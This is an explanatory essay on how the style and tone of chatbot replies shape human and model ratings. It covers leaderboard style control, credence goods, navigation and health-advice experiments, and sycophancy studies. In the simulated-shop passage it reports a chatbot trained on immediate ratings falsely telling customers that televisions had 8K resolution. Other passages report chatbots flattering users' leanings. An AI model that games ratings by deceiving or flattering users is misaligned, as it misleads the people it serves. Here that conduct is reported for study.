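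But participants left most of the citations unchecked. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 moved the mouse over one at least once to see its web address, but together they checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them. Trust averaged 7.55 when they checked random citations and 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference small enough to be chance. Checking may have removed the benefit of the links, or people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check. Even the matching links didn't show where an answer came from, because the researchers found them by searching the web after the chatbot had written it.

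### Dresses, wine and appendixes

A rater usually judges a reply before anyone has used it. How much that matters depends on when the quality of the text becomes visible. Economists similarly classify goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. In "Information and Consumer Behavior" (1970), Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which a buyer can determine by inspecting a product before buying it, from experience qualities, which a buyer can't determine beforehand. His example of a search quality is the style of a dress. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives wine as an example of an experience good, because its quality becomes clear only when somebody drinks it.

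Some purchases leave the buyer in doubt even after that. Economists call these credence goods, a term they credit to Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). Repairs are a typical case. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006) points out that a customer who has paid the bill may still worry that the expert charged for work that was unnecessary or never done. The examples in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* include new brake shoes that a garage fits too early, which work just as well as ones the car needed, and a patient who recovers after losing a healthy appendix. Bad results can mislead too. A wisdom tooth that was sound at the last check-up may start to hurt later, so the pain doesn't prove that the dentist missed something.

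Nelson wrote about qualities of a product, and most texts have qualities of more than one kind:

| Text | Visible on reading | Visible in use | Doubtful even afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A poem about a harbour | Rhythm, images, mood | Whether it still pleases on a second reading | Very little |
| An explanation of why the sky is blue | Clear wording, sensible order | Whether the reader can now explain why sunsets are red | Whether a detail was wrong, if nobody ever tests it |
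| Medical advice | Plain language, a kind manner | Whether the symptoms go away | Whether they would have gone away without the advice |

Style is mostly visible on reading, and raters have the best evidence about qualities they can see that way. Those qualities are nearly everything the user wants from a poem, but they are only a small part of what matters in medical advice. A rater who wants to judge the rest of the advice has to infer it, and a kind manner may be the best clue on the page. In the tenant's reply, anyone can see the layout at once, and the tenant will learn by trying whether the steps are practical. But if the landlord pays after her letter, she may never find out whether the law also entitled her to compensation.

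### Rating after the outcome

When the quality of a reply becomes clear in use, a developer can ask for the rating later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried a version of this in a simulated shop. A chatbot advised a customer on three products whose features only the chatbot could see, and language models played both the customer and the rater. A purchase scored −1 if the product didn't meet the customer's requirement, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a £500 purchase scored 0.8 if the cheapest suitable product was £400.

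When the rating came straight after the conversation, training raised the ratings but lowered the purchase scores, which eventually fell below zero, meaning that customers would on average have been better off buying nothing. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the trained chatbot claimed that two of the televisions had it although none did. In the other version of the training, the researchers simulated the purchase, showed the rater what the customer would have discovered, and then asked for a rating. Ratings and purchase scores then rose together. The researchers also report that people in an online study did better with the chatbot trained this way and were more satisfied with it.

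Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to whose expectations go into the rating. A rating given straight after the conversation depends on how good the customer expects the purchase to be, and the chatbot can raise that expectation just by describing the product more favourably. The simulated outcome depends instead on which product the customer bought. The simulation may contain mistakes, but the chatbot's wording doesn't affect them, so raising false hopes doesn't improve the result.

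The shop example doesn't isolate the effect of style, because a false claim about resolution is an error of content. But the same reasoning applies to an optimistic tone, which also raises expectations without improving the product. Delaying the rating works in the shop because the buyer eventually finds out whether the television is 8K. A patient who lost a healthy appendix might never learn that it was healthy, and could still give the surgeon the highest rating years later.

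### What a service delivers, and how

Research on services draws a distinction that closely resembles the one between what an agent achieves and how, which underlies the rule of rewarding only the former. In *A Service Quality Model and its Marketing Implications*, Grönroos (1984) separates technical quality, what the customer receives, from functional quality, how the customer receives it. At a garage, technical quality is the state of the repaired car, and functional quality includes whether the mechanic was polite. After testing his model on a sample of business executives, Grönroos concluded that functional quality is a very important part of how customers perceive a service, and that the dimensions of quality are interrelated. Because this finding concerns perception, it gives a reason to expect manner to affect ratings, even though a polite mechanic can still do bad work.

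The distinction is easy to apply at the garage because the mechanic's manner is separate from the car the customer drives away. It is harder to apply when the delivery is the service. If a parent reads a bedtime story in a flat voice, the child will still be disappointed, even after hearing every word. Similarly, someone who talks to a chatbot for company comes mostly for the way it talks. Leaving tone out of the reward because it is the "how" of the conversation would leave out most of the service.

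When the user wants a text to send to someone else, a chatbot's reply may contain both the tone of the text and the tone in which the chatbot delivers it. Suppose a chatbot introduces the condolence letter from the earlier example with "Happy to help! Here's a heartfelt letter for you." The letter's warmth is part of what the user will send, but the widow will never read the cheerful introduction. A rater who prefers this reply because it is "warmer" rewards both tones with the same vote.

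## How much of a rating is style, and whose rating it is

A single vote doesn't show whether the rater chose a reply for its content or its style. Many votes can show more, because raters compare the same two chatbots many times, and the replies vary in length and layout from one comparison to the next. Arena, the public voting site, has used this variation to estimate how strongly style is associated with winning.

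### Adding style to the formula

In August 2024 the site's name was Chatbot Arena, and a research group called LMSYS ran it. Two results needed explaining. OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini ranked near the top, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than people's experience with them suggested. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* presents a correction called style control, which adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

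P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

The style terms work like the citation term in Miroyan and colleagues' study, with γ in place of β. Each z measures how far reply A exceeds reply B in one feature (length, headers, bold text or lists). Every model has its own strength in the regression, so the style terms have to explain what the strengths can't, namely why one model beats another in some comparisons and loses to it in others.

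For each feature,

z = normalise((A − B) / (A + B))

Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. A difference of 20 tokens gives 20/1,020, or about 0.02, for replies of 500 and 520 tokens, but 20/60, or about 0.33, for replies of 20 and 40. Normalising puts the four features on a common scale so that their coefficients are comparable. LMSYS's post doesn't define this step, but one unit is presumably one standard deviation, a typical difference between two replies.

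The coefficients were 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If two models are equally strong and one reply is a unit ahead in length, that reply's chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−0.249)), or about 56%. Being a unit ahead in all four features raises that to 58%.

A few percentage points can be a large part of a model's lead. Suppose model P beats model Q in 60% of votes, and P's replies are always one unit longer. A 60% win rate corresponds to a gap of 0.405 in the formula. Length accounts for 0.249 of that, so the gap in strength is only 0.156. If the replies were equally long, the formula predicts that P would win 54% of the time.

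These are some of the changes in rank that LMSYS reported:

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

Five models had tied for sixth on all prompts, so a small correction was enough to separate them. The leader kept its place, which means style wasn't the only reason it ranked first.

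When LMSYS also fitted the formula without the length term, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, and the one for bold text from 0.019 to 0.056. Longer replies tend to contain more lists and bold text, so without a length term, the formatting coefficients include some of the effect of length. Similarly, if longer replies also tend to be better researched and the formula has no term for research, the length coefficient can include some of the effect of research.

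### Cheerful, neutral and rude replies

In April 2025 LMArena extended the correction to tone. Its *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes how the site used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort the chatbot's side of each conversation into one of five tones, from very negative to very positive. The site added a term to the formula for each tone and one for the number of emojis.

Length still had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238. The coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone, 0.015 for a positive tone, −0.026 for a neutral tone and −0.043 for a negative tone. Emojis made almost no difference (−0.004). When tone and emojis were added to the formula, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose.

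The effect of tone looks larger in the plain win rates, which don't adjust for length or for which models wrote the replies. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time, but a cheerful reply may win because it is also longer or comes from a stronger model. When LMArena left length and formatting out of the formula, the coefficient for a very positive tone rose from 0.029 to 0.042.

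Very negative replies did surprisingly well, beating negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena thinks this is likely due to prompts such as "Roast me", where the user wants the chatbot to be rude. A polite reply to such a prompt doesn't do what the user asked. The coefficient for a very negative tone was close to zero (−0.003), possibly because it averages over people who wanted an insult and people who got one without asking.

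LMArena's examples of the five tones also show how tone gets mixed up with correctness. In the negative example, a user asks how many sisters Sally has if she has three brothers and each brother has two sisters. The chatbot tells the user that there was no need to mention that Sally is a girl, then answers seven, when the correct answer is one. In the very negative example, a user asks when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the chatbot replies that this never happened and that the question is nonsense. People who vote against the reply about Sally may be objecting to the wrong answer, but the reply about Egypt is right, so a vote against it would penalise a correct answer. The formula has no term for correctness, so the coefficients for tone can include some of the effect of correctness.

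### What the coefficient leaves open

Length can win a vote through any of style's four roles, and each vote raises the coefficient in the same way. The coefficient therefore doesn't show how many voters the extra words helped and how many they misled.

The argument for removing the effect of length is that developers can exploit it. If longer replies win more votes, a developer can raise a model's ranking by training it to pad its answers, and users have more to read without learning more. The ranking would also mislead anyone using it to choose a model for factual accuracy.

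But a reply that sets out its reasoning step by step may be both longer and better, as LMSYS acknowledges. The formula marks a model down for extra length at the same rate whether the model is explaining its work or repeating itself. In the earlier example, 54% is the fairer measure of P's lead over Q if P's extra words were repetition, but 60% is fairer if they were a worked example that the user needed, because the correction then removes credit for useful content.

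The votes alone can't show which is right. An experimenter could find out by lengthening some replies at random without adding information. LMSYS wrote in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

LMSYS hoped that the corrected strengths would come closer to each model's "intrinsic ability". Correcting for style makes more sense the less a request is about style. LMSYS's description suits factual questions, where the wording is mostly a way to convey information, but not the poem about a harbour at night, where choosing the words is most of the ability the user wants.

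Some corrections don't raise this difficulty. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site began counting votes in May 2026 from a new kind of comparison that interrupts an ordinary chat, and found two biases in them. Users favoured the reply on the left and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term to correct for each bias. Nobody benefits from having a reply on the left, so removing that effect loses nothing of value. Mathematically, the term for the left-hand side works like the term for length, and people have to decide which of the two effects is an error. LMSYS similarly wrote in 2024 that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation.

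Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that corrects for length, formatting and loading time. Loading time is not part of the text, although a user in a hurry may reasonably care about it.

LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a page that tracks the scores, noted in its entry for the 28 October 2026 edition that style control is now the default for Arena's text ranking. But in August 2025, Arena stopped applying it by default to its ranking of chatbots with web search, because it had noticed that style affects votes differently there. Miroyan and colleagues' study of search votes found a length coefficient of 0.33, larger than 0.249. So even as a description of what voters do, the 0.249 figure holds only for ordinary chat on one site in the summer of 2024.

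### Errors behind good prose

The main worry about style is that it hides mistakes. To test this, Wu and Aji (2025), in *Style Over Substance*, had a language model write answers with deliberate flaws. Crowd workers, experts and language models then compared them. The answers with factual errors got better ratings than those that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

Raters can spot a grammatical mistake just by reading, but to notice a factual error they have to know the fact or look it up. The result for short answers is harder to interpret, because an answer that is too short may leave out information the user needs, which is a failure of content.

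Wu and Aji then asked for separate ratings on several dimensions instead of a single score. This made the language models much better judges, particularly of factual accuracy. It didn't significantly improve the ratings of the crowd workers, who would still need to know the facts to judge accuracy.

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) examined ratings by language models. Developers had been using these judges to show that their training methods improved chatbots. The paper found no correlation between the judges' preferences and tests of safety, world knowledge and instruction following. The judges put style ahead of both factual accuracy and safety.

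Both studies tested models that developers have since replaced, but newer work has found related problems. *Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark called EmoPrefer, in which people watch a video clip and choose the more accurate of two AI-written descriptions of the emotions in it. Other models then try to predict their choice, and a good score is supposed to show that a model has understood the video.

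Yang and colleagues built a predictor whose only inputs were the length of each video description and which system had written it. It scored 65.8 on a scale where guessing scores about 50, while a model trained to use the video, sound and text scored 66.8. Length alone scored 56.1, so most of the predictor's success came from the identity of the system. The systems' win rates ranged from 32% to 79%. The trained models weren't given the systems' names, but they could have identified them from the wording, since a simple classifier did so with 99.5% accuracy.

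In 552 of the 1,625 pairs, people preferred the description from the system with the worse record. The trained models still chose the system with the better record in 63% to 80% of these pairs, apparently because they had learned whose writing people usually prefer.

A system might win 79% of the time because its descriptions are more accurate, not because people chose by style, and Yang and colleagues say their results don't show that human preferences are inherently stylistic. They also tried to train a model whose score for content had no correlation with length or with the author's record. The model scored 50.5, about the same as guessing. They note that the correction may have removed quality along with style, which is the same risk Arena takes with length.

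Arena reported in September 2026 that model judges prefer their own replies 70% more often than humans do. This may be another preference for a style, since a model can favour its own way of writing without identifying the writing as its own. But a model could also prefer its own reply because it makes the same mistakes when judging as it did when writing.

In July 2026 Arena addressed hidden errors more directly by adding an optional ranking for factual accuracy. A system extracts the claims in each reply that can be checked on the web, and AI search agents estimate the probability that each is true. The reply with the higher average probability wins, and a wider margin counts as a stronger win. These results get 25% of the weight in the ranking, and users' votes get the other 75%. In the announcement, Arena defends votes for good presentation: "Rewarding style is not an incorrect thing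 to do." Its concern is style that obscures errors.

In ordinary chat, replies contained five checkable claims on average, and 87% of them were true, which works out to roughly two false claims for every three replies. Models that did well with voters were only slightly more accurate than others, and most of the top models lost points as the weight on accuracy increased.

Voters may have known that a reply contained a slip and still found it more useful, so we can't assume that style fooled them. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) compares a very helpful reply that is 90% true with one that is entirely true but contains little information, and suggests that only someone facing extremely high stakes would prefer the second. The method counts a reply with no checkable claims as tied on accuracy with one whose claims are true, so it relies on the votes to penalise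 evasive answers.

Checking a reply's claims avoids having to decide whether length is good or bad, because a long reply keeps credit for useful detail and loses it for details that are wrong. But the check covers only what can be confirmed on the web. It can't show whether the kind sentence in the reply to the tenant gave her the courage to write to her landlord, or whether it suited her at all.

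### The person in the conversation and the person reading it later

A contractor who ranks replies to someone else's prompt has to guess how that person would react. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) measured how closely such guesses match the reactions of the people in the conversation.

The researchers recruited 39 people online, who had 314 conversations of about ten turns each with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1. In half of the conversations, the person described an emotional experience, and in the rest they asked about a topic such as the piano. The researchers told the chatbot to match the person's way of speaking, told it to use a different one, or gave it no instructions about style. Afterwards, the person rated the conversation from 1 to 5 on several questions, including how much they liked it and how similar the chatbot's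 style was to their own. For 96 of the conversations, three outsiders read the transcript and answered the same questions as if they had been the user.

The table shows the correlation between various ratings and how much users liked the conversation. A correlation of 1 means the two ratings put the conversations in the same order, and 0 means they were unrelated.

| Rating | Emotional conversations | Factual conversations |
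|---|---|---|
| User's rating of similarity in style | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Outsiders' rating of similarity in style | −0.19 | 0.19 |
| Outsiders' liking for the conversation | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Outsiders' rating of consistency | 0.17 | 0.47 |

Users tended to like conversations in which they felt the chatbot spoke as they did. Outsiders' judgments of that similarity barely predicted what users liked, and in emotional conversations, outsiders' own preferences barely predicted it either.

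In one conversation, a user talked about preparing a tax return and the chatbot answered with remarks like "Ah, taxes!" and "huh?" The user gave it 2 out of 5 for similarity, but the outsiders gave it 4.33 on average. Numaya and colleagues suggest that the user started more formally and drifted towards the chatbot's casual tone. Someone reading the transcript would see two speakers who ended up sounding alike, while the user may have remembered having to adjust.

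The high correlations don't prove that matching a user's style makes the user like a chatbot more. Each user gave both ratings at the same time, and someone who enjoyed the conversation may have rated everything about it generously. Ratings of the chatbot's empathy correlated just as strongly with liking, at 0.74.

The low correlations may also be due to poor agreement among the three outsiders, since an average of three inconsistent ratings can't predict anything very well. But the outsiders also agreed poorly about whether the chatbot was consistent, and their average rating on that question still had a correlation of 0.47 with the users' liking in factual conversations. Outsiders therefore seem better at judging whether a conversation holds together than whether its style suits the person in it. The study covered only 96 conversations, so this is only a reasonable interpretation.

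### One ranking for everybody

Arena's votes are better than a contractor's guesses in one respect, because the voter is normally the person who wrote the prompt. Members of the site's online community used to vote on videos that somebody else had requested, but since March 2026 only the author of a video prompt can vote. Even so, the ranking combines everybody's votes into one list, and a user's taste may differ from the average.

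Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, compared the general ranking of models with personal rankings for 115 people who had each voted at least 25 times in an early public release of Arena's data. They calculated the personal rankings with both the Bradley–Terry formula and Elo, a method from chess that adjusts scores a little after every result. The average correlation between a personal ranking and the general one was 0.43 with Elo and only 0.04 with Bradley–Terry. Under Bradley–Terry, the general ranking was almost no help in predicting which models a typical user preferred.

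Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that people's preferences differ greatly and that a single ranking serves most users badly. But chance could explain much of this result. These people asked an average of 59 questions each, and the data covered 20 models, so a typical person saw each model about six times. A model that wins 60% of its comparisons in the long run has an 18% chance of winning two or fewer of six. Personal rankings would therefore differ from the general one even if everybody had the same taste. The large gap between 0.43 and 0.04, from the same votes, also suggests that the method matters a great deal with so few votes. Splitting each person's votes in half and comparing the two rankings would show how much of the disagreement is stable.

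Personal rankings could differ for good reasons besides taste in style. People asked about different subjects, and a programmer may prefer one model because it writes better code. Gârbacea and colleagues found that subjects and writing style together helped predict a person's ranking, so their result supports ranking models for particular users more clearly than it supports any claim about tone.

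An average rating can hide disagreement about tone, even when there are plenty of votes. Suppose that 55% of votes favour a warm reply over a plain one. Every user might lean slightly towards warmth, or 55% of users might always want it and the other 45% never. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the warm reply the same advantage in both cases, a gap of 0.2. Training on that score rewards a chatbot for writing warmly to everyone. This does little harm if everyone leans slightly towards warmth, but if users are divided, 45% of them always get a tone they dislike.

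A factual error, such as the wrong boiling point for water, is wrong for every user, so a contractor who finds it has found it for all of them. But if a contractor dislikes a joke, that shows only that one reader dislikes it. Asking more contractors would give a better estimate of how many people dislike the joke, but wouldn't show whether the next user does.

If tone is part of what a chatbot delivers, the best evidence of whether it was right is the reaction of the person who receives it. Hired raters can still catch a tone that most people reject, such as a dismissive answer to a polite question, and they can check whether a reply follows an explicit request for formality. But when reasonable people want different things, a developer learns more by asking the user, or by letting the user choose the tone, than by averaging the opinions of people the reply wasn't written for. Even the user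 may be the wrong person to ask if someone else will read the result, since a colleague who requests a condolence letter can only guess how it will sound to the widow.

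## What tone does to the person who reads it

The reader of a reply is the best judge of whether its tone was pleasant, but may be a poor judge of whether it helped, because people can enjoy a conversation that gives them bad advice or resent a curt answer that solves their problem. To find out whether a pleasing tone goes with a good result, researchers have to vary how a chatbot talks, then measure separately what people think of it and how well they do.

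### Directions to an embassy

*Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of tone with a map task. Its 470 American participants imagined arriving at the train station of an unfamiliar capital with no phone or documents, and had eight minutes to find their country's embassy. For directions, 155 asked a friendly version of a chatbot called NAVI, 157 asked a direct version, and 158 clicked through eight written instructions. When participants thought they knew the answer, numbers appeared on the map's 15 buildings and they picked one, so a blind guess would be right about 7% of the time.

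Both versions of NAVI ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and described the same route, which went west to a church, north to the town hall and then east towards a castle near the embassy. The researchers instructed one version to be warm, helpful and polite, and the other to be brief and curt. These are the average results:

| Measure | Direct NAVI | Friendly NAVI |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the conversation (19 to 133) | 95.9 | 101.9 |
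| Participants who chose the right building | 62% | 76% |
| "NAVI effectively helped me solve the task" (1 to 7) | 5.98 | 6.16 |
| "The conversation felt natural and human-like" (1 to 7) | 4.92 | 5.12 |

The differences in satisfaction and success are statistically significant, though the 14-point gap in success could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 24 points. The differences in the last two rows are small enough to be due to chance.

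The people with written instructions did best. Derner and colleagues suggest that thinking up questions and reading the answers took effort that a simple task with a visible map didn't require. But the written instructions contained four details that NAVI was to reveal only if someone asked. For example, the map showed more than one church, and participants were supposed to turn north at the tallest. A participant who never asked which church to turn at could choose the wrong one. The result therefore doesn't show that a conversation is a worse way to give the same directions.

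The hidden details also complicate the comparison between the two tones. The researchers forbade the direct version from suggesting any follow-up or clarification. They placed no such ban on the friendly version, and told it to offer local tips and to repeat the route patiently from the beginning if the participant got confused. A curt chatbot can repeat a route too ("Start again. Four blocks west."), so some or all of the 14 points may have come from the repetition rather than the warmth. Derner and colleagues acknowledge that they varied a whole style of communication, not just the wording.

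The paper's explanation is that encouragement kept people working at the task. Successful participants did send about 1.8 more messages than unsuccessful ones. But people who talked to the friendly version didn't send significantly more messages than those who talked to the direct one, so there is little sign that friendliness worked by prolonging the conversation. It may have led people to ask better questions, which a message count wouldn't show.

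### Satisfied without knowing the answer

With tone and other factors held equal, people who chose the right building scored only 2.3 points higher on satisfaction than people who chose the wrong one, a difference that could be chance. This is less surprising given that the researchers never told participants whether they had chosen correctly. They were in the same position as the customer in Liang and colleagues' simulated shop who rates the chatbot before finding out what the television can do.

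The friendly version's users were considerably more successful, but they didn't rate it as significantly more helpful. A developer comparing the two versions would have learned almost nothing from the helpfulness ratings, and would have picked the version with better results by using the satisfaction scores, but for reasons that had little to do with finding the embassy.

People who used chatbots often were more satisfied with NAVI and less likely to find the building. Each step up a seven-point scale of chatbot use was associated with about 2.6 more points of satisfaction and 16% lower odds of success. A developer who relied mainly on feedback from regular users would therefore be hearing from people who were more satisfied but less likely to succeed. Derner and colleagues suggest that frequent users may rely on a chatbot's guidance and check it less against the map.

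Participants gave the friendly conversation a higher satisfaction score but did not rate it as significantly more helpful, and the difference in satisfaction remained after the researchers took success into account. This suggests that they enjoyed the tone for its own sake. However, the satisfaction questionnaire, which Derner and colleagues adapted from one about conversations between people, partly measures friendliness. Its 19 statements include "NAVI genuinely wanted to get to know me" and "I felt that we could laugh easily together". Someone could agree more strongly with these about a warm chatbot without having enjoyed the conversation more. A statement about wanting another conversation like this one is a closer measure of enjoyment, but the score combines all 19.

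The friendly version may have helped women more than men. Women's odds of success were nearly three times as high with it, while men showed no clear difference. But the difference between the effects on women and men was not statistically significant, so it could easily be due to chance. Derner and colleagues warn against giving women a friendly chatbot and men a direct one on this evidence, and recommend letting users choose.

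### A chatbot that agrees and still changes minds

The participants in the navigation task had no prior opinion about where the embassy was, so NAVI couldn't flatter them by agreeing. People who ask for advice often do have an opinion, and a pleasing chatbot may tell them they are right, which could reinforce their mistakes.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with about 1,500 Americans and 30 kinds of decision, most with real money at stake. In one, participants have $3 and decide how much to send to a stranger. The experimenters double the amount sent, but there is a 10% chance that it gets lost. In others, participants decide how much to invest in a fund or work out how large a tax bill is.

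Each participant faced ten of the decisions. Before each one, they said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". Then they either decided without help or first talked to a chatbot for a few minutes. Some of the chatbots had ordinary instructions, and others had an added instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. Half of all the chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and half on the later GPT-5.2.

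The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 considerations for and against the choices, then used another language model to identify which came up in each conversation. On average, 62% of the considerations the chatbot raised supported the participant's leaning. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration when it favoured that leaning than when it didn't. With the added instruction, the difference grew to 59 points. The ordinary chatbot was also more flattering than critical in all 30 kinds of decision, and the chatbot with the added instruction flattered people even more.

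To see how the conversations affected people, the researchers compared those who had leaned towards generosity with those who had leaned away from it. In an invented example, the first group sends $2.00 on average without a chatbot and the second sends $0.60, a gap of $1.40. If a chatbot makes both groups surer of themselves, the gap widens. If it gives both groups second thoughts, they might send $1.80 and $0.80, which narrows the gap to $1.00.

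Talking to the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations on average across the 30 decisions. The gap narrowed significantly in ten of them and widened significantly in only one. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% thought the chatbot would widen the gap.

A chatbot that mostly agrees with people can still move them away from their initial leanings. Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot did this because it also gave people enough useful information to outweigh the flattery. Someone who leans towards sending a large sum has probably already thought of some reasons to do so. If the chatbot offers five reasons in favour and three against, the person may already know the five but not the three. Consistent with this, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on decisions that had a correct answer.

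For the other decisions, it is harder to say whether people chose better. A generous person who has second thoughts and sends less money hasn't necessarily corrected a mistake. Conlon and Schwardmann report that participants felt more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, and take this as a sign that the advice was informative. But confidence is weak evidence, because a chatbot that only flattered people might also make them more confident.

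The more sycophantic chatbot was less effective at narrowing the gap, although it didn't widen it significantly compared with no chatbot. Participants also rated it less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that fewer of them wanted to use it again. In this case, a developer who followed users' ratings would have chosen the less sycophantic chatbot, which did more to make users reconsider.

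Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current chatbots may already be about as flattering as people like. They sent the participants' standard opening messages to 54 other models and found that their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average. But they didn't test a chatbot less sycophantic than the ordinary one, which participants might have enjoyed more, or much less.

The experiment also doesn't isolate tone. The added instruction made the chatbot both more flattering and more one-sided, so people may have minded the missing arguments rather than the compliments. Agreement and flattery can have separate effects. Conlon and Schwardmann cite an experiment by Sun and Wang on attitudes to self-driving cars. In it, a chatbot that agreed with people without flattering them gained their trust but left their attitudes largely unchanged.

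### Advice about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues reached a more worrying result in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), which studied advice about conflicts with other people, including some from the participants' own lives. People who received sycophantic advice became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated this advice as better, trusted its source more and were more willing to use it again. A chatbot trained on those ratings would learn to give the advice that left people less willing to reconcile.

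The two sets of experiments seem to contradict each other because they compared different things. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with one designed to resist sycophancy, and didn't measure what people would have done without any AI. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 50% of people would apologise after thinking about a quarrel alone, 65% after talking to a chatbot that challenges them, and 52% after talking to one that takes their side. The sycophantic chatbot then does much worse than the challenging one but slightly better than no chatbot. In Conlon and Schwardmann's own results, extra sycophancy similarly reduced the effect of talking to a chatbot but didn't reverse it.

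The difference in ratings may have a similar explanation. Participants in Cheng, Lee and colleagues' study preferred a chatbot that took their side to one that didn't, while those in Conlon and Schwardmann's preferred one that moderately favoured their side to one that favoured it heavily. Both preferences make sense if people like some validation and tire of too much. But no single experiment has tested the full range of validation, and the right amount may depend on the subject.

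Flattery could do particular damage when a user asks about a quarrel, because the chatbot hears only the user's side and is less likely to supply a missing fact that would change the user's mind. With a tax bill, the chatbot needs only the tax rules and the income, and the user can give it both. People also have more reason to want to be right about a quarrel with a friend than about someone else's tax bill.

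Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured what people said they were willing to do, while most of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants made choices that affected their earnings. Someone who leaves a conversation feeling vindicated about a quarrel may still apologise the next morning. Researchers would need to follow up with both people in the quarrel to find out how often that happens.

### Ginger instead of chemotherapy

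A chatbot can mislead people without agreeing with them. In September 2026 several news outlets reported that people are more likely to believe false health advice from a chatty chatbot. Their source was *Chat but Verify*, an article by Liao and Sundar in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*. Liao and Sundar told 477 adults that they were testing a new AI health assistant, and had the assistant give them false information. One of the false claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy, according to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), an account from Pennsylvania State University, where Sundar works.

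Digital Trends' *AI chatbots can mislead you* describes a study in which some participants used a conversational version of an assistant and the others got instant, impersonal replies. The conversational version remembered details, made small talk and displayed its answers gradually, as if someone were typing. People found false information more credible when it came from that version.

Liao and Sundar trace this to an assumption that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgments and don't notice emotions. The conversational version weakened that assumption, and people who held it less strongly trusted the assistant more. This explanation is less secure than the finding that style affected trust, because the experimenters assigned the style at random but couldn't do the same with the assumption. The Russian newspaper Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным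 советам о здоровье* (2026) adds that the conversational style didn't make people think the assistant was more accurate or objective, even though they trusted it more.

Small talk is a cue, like "I am certain" in the earlier example, except that it isn't even presented as evidence. A chatbot that remembers someone's name and asks about their day hasn't shown that it knows anything about cancer. According to Век, all the participants got the same prepared dialogue, so neither group had a better reason than the other to believe it.

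Liao and Sundar also varied whether people could check the information. Some had no way to check it, some saw only a sign that it might be wrong, some had to click a button to check it before continuing, and some could choose whether to click. The sign alone had little effect. People who checked found the information less credible, but only 61 of the 122 who had a choice did so. A warning under a friendly reply is therefore unlikely to undo much of the effect of the friendliness, because it doesn't make anyone check the facts.

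The experiment is a limited guide to real harm. Participants chose from sample prompts instead of asking about their own health, and they rated the advice without having to act on it. A cancer patient who reads that ginger works better than chemotherapy would probably ask somebody else before giving up treatment. The conversational version also differed in more than tone, since it included memory of earlier details and a typing effect.

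### When more trust is good for the reader

NAVI's directions were right, and the health assistant's claims were false. This difference may explain much of why a friendly manner went with better results in one experiment and looks harmful in the other. Suppose that a warm tone makes a reader more likely to follow advice, whatever the advice is. Let t be the increase in that likelihood, q the chance that the advice is right, b the benefit of following right advice and c the cost of following wrong advice. On average, the warm tone then changes the reader's result by

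t × (q × b − (1 − q) × c)

Extra trust can only help when q is 1, as in the navigation task, and can only hurt when q is 0, as in the health experiment. Most chatbots' advice falls somewhere in between, where the effect of extra trust depends on the stakes. If wrong advice about a recipe does about as much harm as right advice does good, the warm tone helps whenever the advice is right more than half the time. If wrong medical advice does ten times as much harm as right advice does good, the advice has to be right more than about 91% of the time for the warm tone to help.

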